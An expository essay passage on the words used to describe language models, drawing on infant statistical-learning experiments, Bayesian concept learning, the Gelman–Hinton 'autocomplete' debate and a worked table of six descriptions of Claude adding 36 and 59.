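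Shalizi's notes show how to call a network "statistical" without implying that it is uninteresting. He pairs the dismissive remark "It's Just a Markov Model" with the astonished "You Can Do That with Just a Markov Model!?!!?!" and makes a similar pair for attention and kernel smoothing. The description is the same in both remarks, but in the first it is a reason to lose interest and in the second it is a puzzle. He finds it humbling that statisticians had been doing a key step in these models for decades, and wonders what else they have missed about tools they thought they understood.

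Shalizi also wants to revive an old complaint about mind-like names. In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned colleagues against "wishful mnemonics", such as calling the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone would still be convinced it understood. Shalizi thinks "attention" is such a name. Human attention selects some things and ignores others, whereas the network's operation gives at least a little weight to every item it can access. He found that, although he could follow the mathematics, the name had kept him from grasping a simple weighted average.

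### Infants count, and also learn rules

"Statistical" is a poor way to tell machines from people, because people learn statistically too, from infancy. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-old infants two minutes of synthetic speech made of four invented words, such as "golatu" and "daropi", in random order and without pauses. The only clue to where a word ended was how often one syllable followed another. "Tu" always followed "la", so its probability after "la" was 1. Any of the other three words could follow "golatu", so the probability of "da" after "tu" was about 1/3. The infants later listened longer to sequences that straddled a word boundary, such as "tudaro", than to the words, so they had evidently picked up something like the probabilities in an n-gram model.

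Three years later, Gary Marcus and colleagues tested whether such ratios were enough. They played seven-month-olds sequences with a fixed pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and then sequences made entirely of new syllables. Infants who had heard the ABA pattern listened longer to "wo fe fe" than to "wo fe wo". Counts of the old syllables couldn't explain this difference, because none of those syllables occurred in the test. Marcus concluded that infants learn abstract rules. Other researchers replied that a neural network could learn the pattern too, if it was first trained to detect whether two syllables were the same. They disagreed about what kind of mechanism finds the rule, and the current disagreement about language models is very similar.

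A calculation can also be statistical and conceptual at once. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum told people that a computer program accepted certain numbers from 1 to 100, gave them examples, and asked which others it would accept. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, most people chose powers of two. Tenenbaum explained this with Bayes' rule. If the examples are random draws from a concept that covers *m* numbers, the probability of drawing *n* particular ones in order is

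P(examples | concept) = (1/*m*)ⁿ

There are 50 even numbers in the range but only six powers of two from 2 upward. A single example therefore favors "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1, and four examples favor it by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. The full model also accounts for how strongly people believe in each concept before seeing any examples. The inference is thoroughly statistical, but it chooses between concepts. In Marr's terms, the model mainly describes the problem that people solve, and it doesn't show that a brain multiplies these fractions.

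These results refute the idea that a statistical learner can't have rules or concepts, but they don't show that language models learn as infants do. Bender objects to the comparison because children learn language in rich social interactions. The infants in both experiments also needed only two minutes, while language models train on trillions of tokens.

In a blog post, *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman compares himself with a chatbot. When someone describes a problem in a research meeting, it reminds him of something, and he responds with a story or suggestion. He considers much of this a form of autocomplete, and often a useful one. At other times he has to stop and reason carefully, which feels as different from autocomplete as running does from jogging. Gelman uses his own experience to dispute Hinton's claim that training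 a system to predict well forces it to understand, since he can respond well with only a shallow understanding.

This is a good reason to doubt that useful answers always require deep understanding. Hinton's claim, though, was about being really good at prediction, and Gelman's conversations don't test prediction at that level. How thinking feels is also weak evidence about how it works. In a comment on the post, Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter mentioned Herbert Simon's theory that people learn by turning slow chains of reasoning into quick associations, so an expert's free association may draw on years of earlier reasoning. A language model's quick answer might likewise come from a procedure that training built into its weights, or it might be a memorized phrase.

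### "Computational" and "conceptual" can mislead too

People who reject "statistical" often say that networks compute. In the broad sense, so does every program, including Infini-gram, which finds the longest matching phrase among trillions of tokens. "It computes" therefore rules out no more than "it's statistical" does. Many listeners will assume it means something more specific and think of a calculator, which applies an exact method to every input. This would mislead them about GPT-J, which got nearly a fifth of simple sums wrong.

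Researchers can make the claim that a network "has a circuit for adding" informative by describing the circuit's procedure and the inputs it works for. But this describes only part of the system. Kelly remarks that even a complete catalogue of circuits would not be a theory of a language model, just as a parts list is not a theory of an engine. A network may have a circuit for adding even if other mechanisms often determine its answers.

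"Conceptual" can suggest abilities that a network lacks. A person who has the concept of a bird can usually tell a typical bird from an odd one, explain the difference, and notice when someone misuses the word. Someone who hears that a network "has the concept" may reasonably expect all of these abilities, but language models have shown some without the others. GPT-4o, for example, defined a rhyme scheme correctly and then got the rhyme wrong. The three marks of a concept (it holds across wordings, it combines, and it plays a causal role in inference) are a narrower claim, and a speaker who means only those has to say so.

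Mind-like words can also suggest that a statement rests on evidence. Kelly argues that training preserves the recurring structure of text but loses the links between particular statements and the evidence for them. So a model can write "according to the 2019 survey" before a figure because such phrases are common in reports, even if it didn't get the figure from a survey. This doesn't always happen, and a system that searches documents can supply a real source. But a reader who thinks of the model as someone who knows the subject may not check the source.

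*Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a thesis critical of the field, goes further and counts even "learning" and "seeing" among the wishful mnemonics. It notes that people in the 19th century compared nerves to telegraph wires, and argues that metaphors do harm once people forget that they are metaphors. Bender makes a related point by quoting a remark that comparing brains to computers gives the human mind "less complexity than is owed". These are good reasons to define "concept" and "learn" carefully, but weaker reasons to avoid the words, because "statistical" and "pattern matching" have misleading associations too.

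### Six ways to describe one sum

The differences are easiest to see when the facts are fairly well known. Here are six things one could say about Claude's answer of 95 to "36 + 59 =".

| Wording | Is it true? | What a listener may expect of other sums |
|---|---|---|
| "It gave a statistically likely continuation." | Yes | Common sums will go better than rare ones |
| "It's just autocomplete." | Only if "autocomplete" covers every way of predicting a token | It will fail on sums that it hasn't met |
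| "The system produced the output 95." | Yes | Nothing in particular |
| "It computed the sum." | Yes | It will be as reliable as a calculator |
| "It understands addition." | That depends on a disputed definition | It can explain its method and notice its mistakes |
| "It combined a rough estimate with a separately calculated last digit, using a method learned from examples." | Yes, as far as the researchers could trace it | The last digit may be right even when the tens are wrong |

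The first wording leads listeners to expect better answers with common numbers, which is reasonable because models have often done better with them. But it doesn't indicate that the network calculated anything, and a listener could easily take it to mean that 95 often followed these numbers in the training text. The third, which follows the advice of Bender and Inie, is the safest and the least informative. "It understands addition" fails because Claude, when asked for its method, wrongly described carrying the one.

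Only the last wording predicts a particular kind of mistake. If the rough estimate were 101 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 105, so the answer would be off by exactly ten. A listener could check whether the model's mistakes on other sums look like this, and if they didn't, the description would need correcting.

This wording is long, and it applies only to one model working in one way. If the same model writes out its working first, it may well carry the one. For most tasks, nobody has traced the mechanism in this much detail, so nobody can give the sixth description. People can still say that the model learned to add from examples, and how often it is right on sums that weren't among them.
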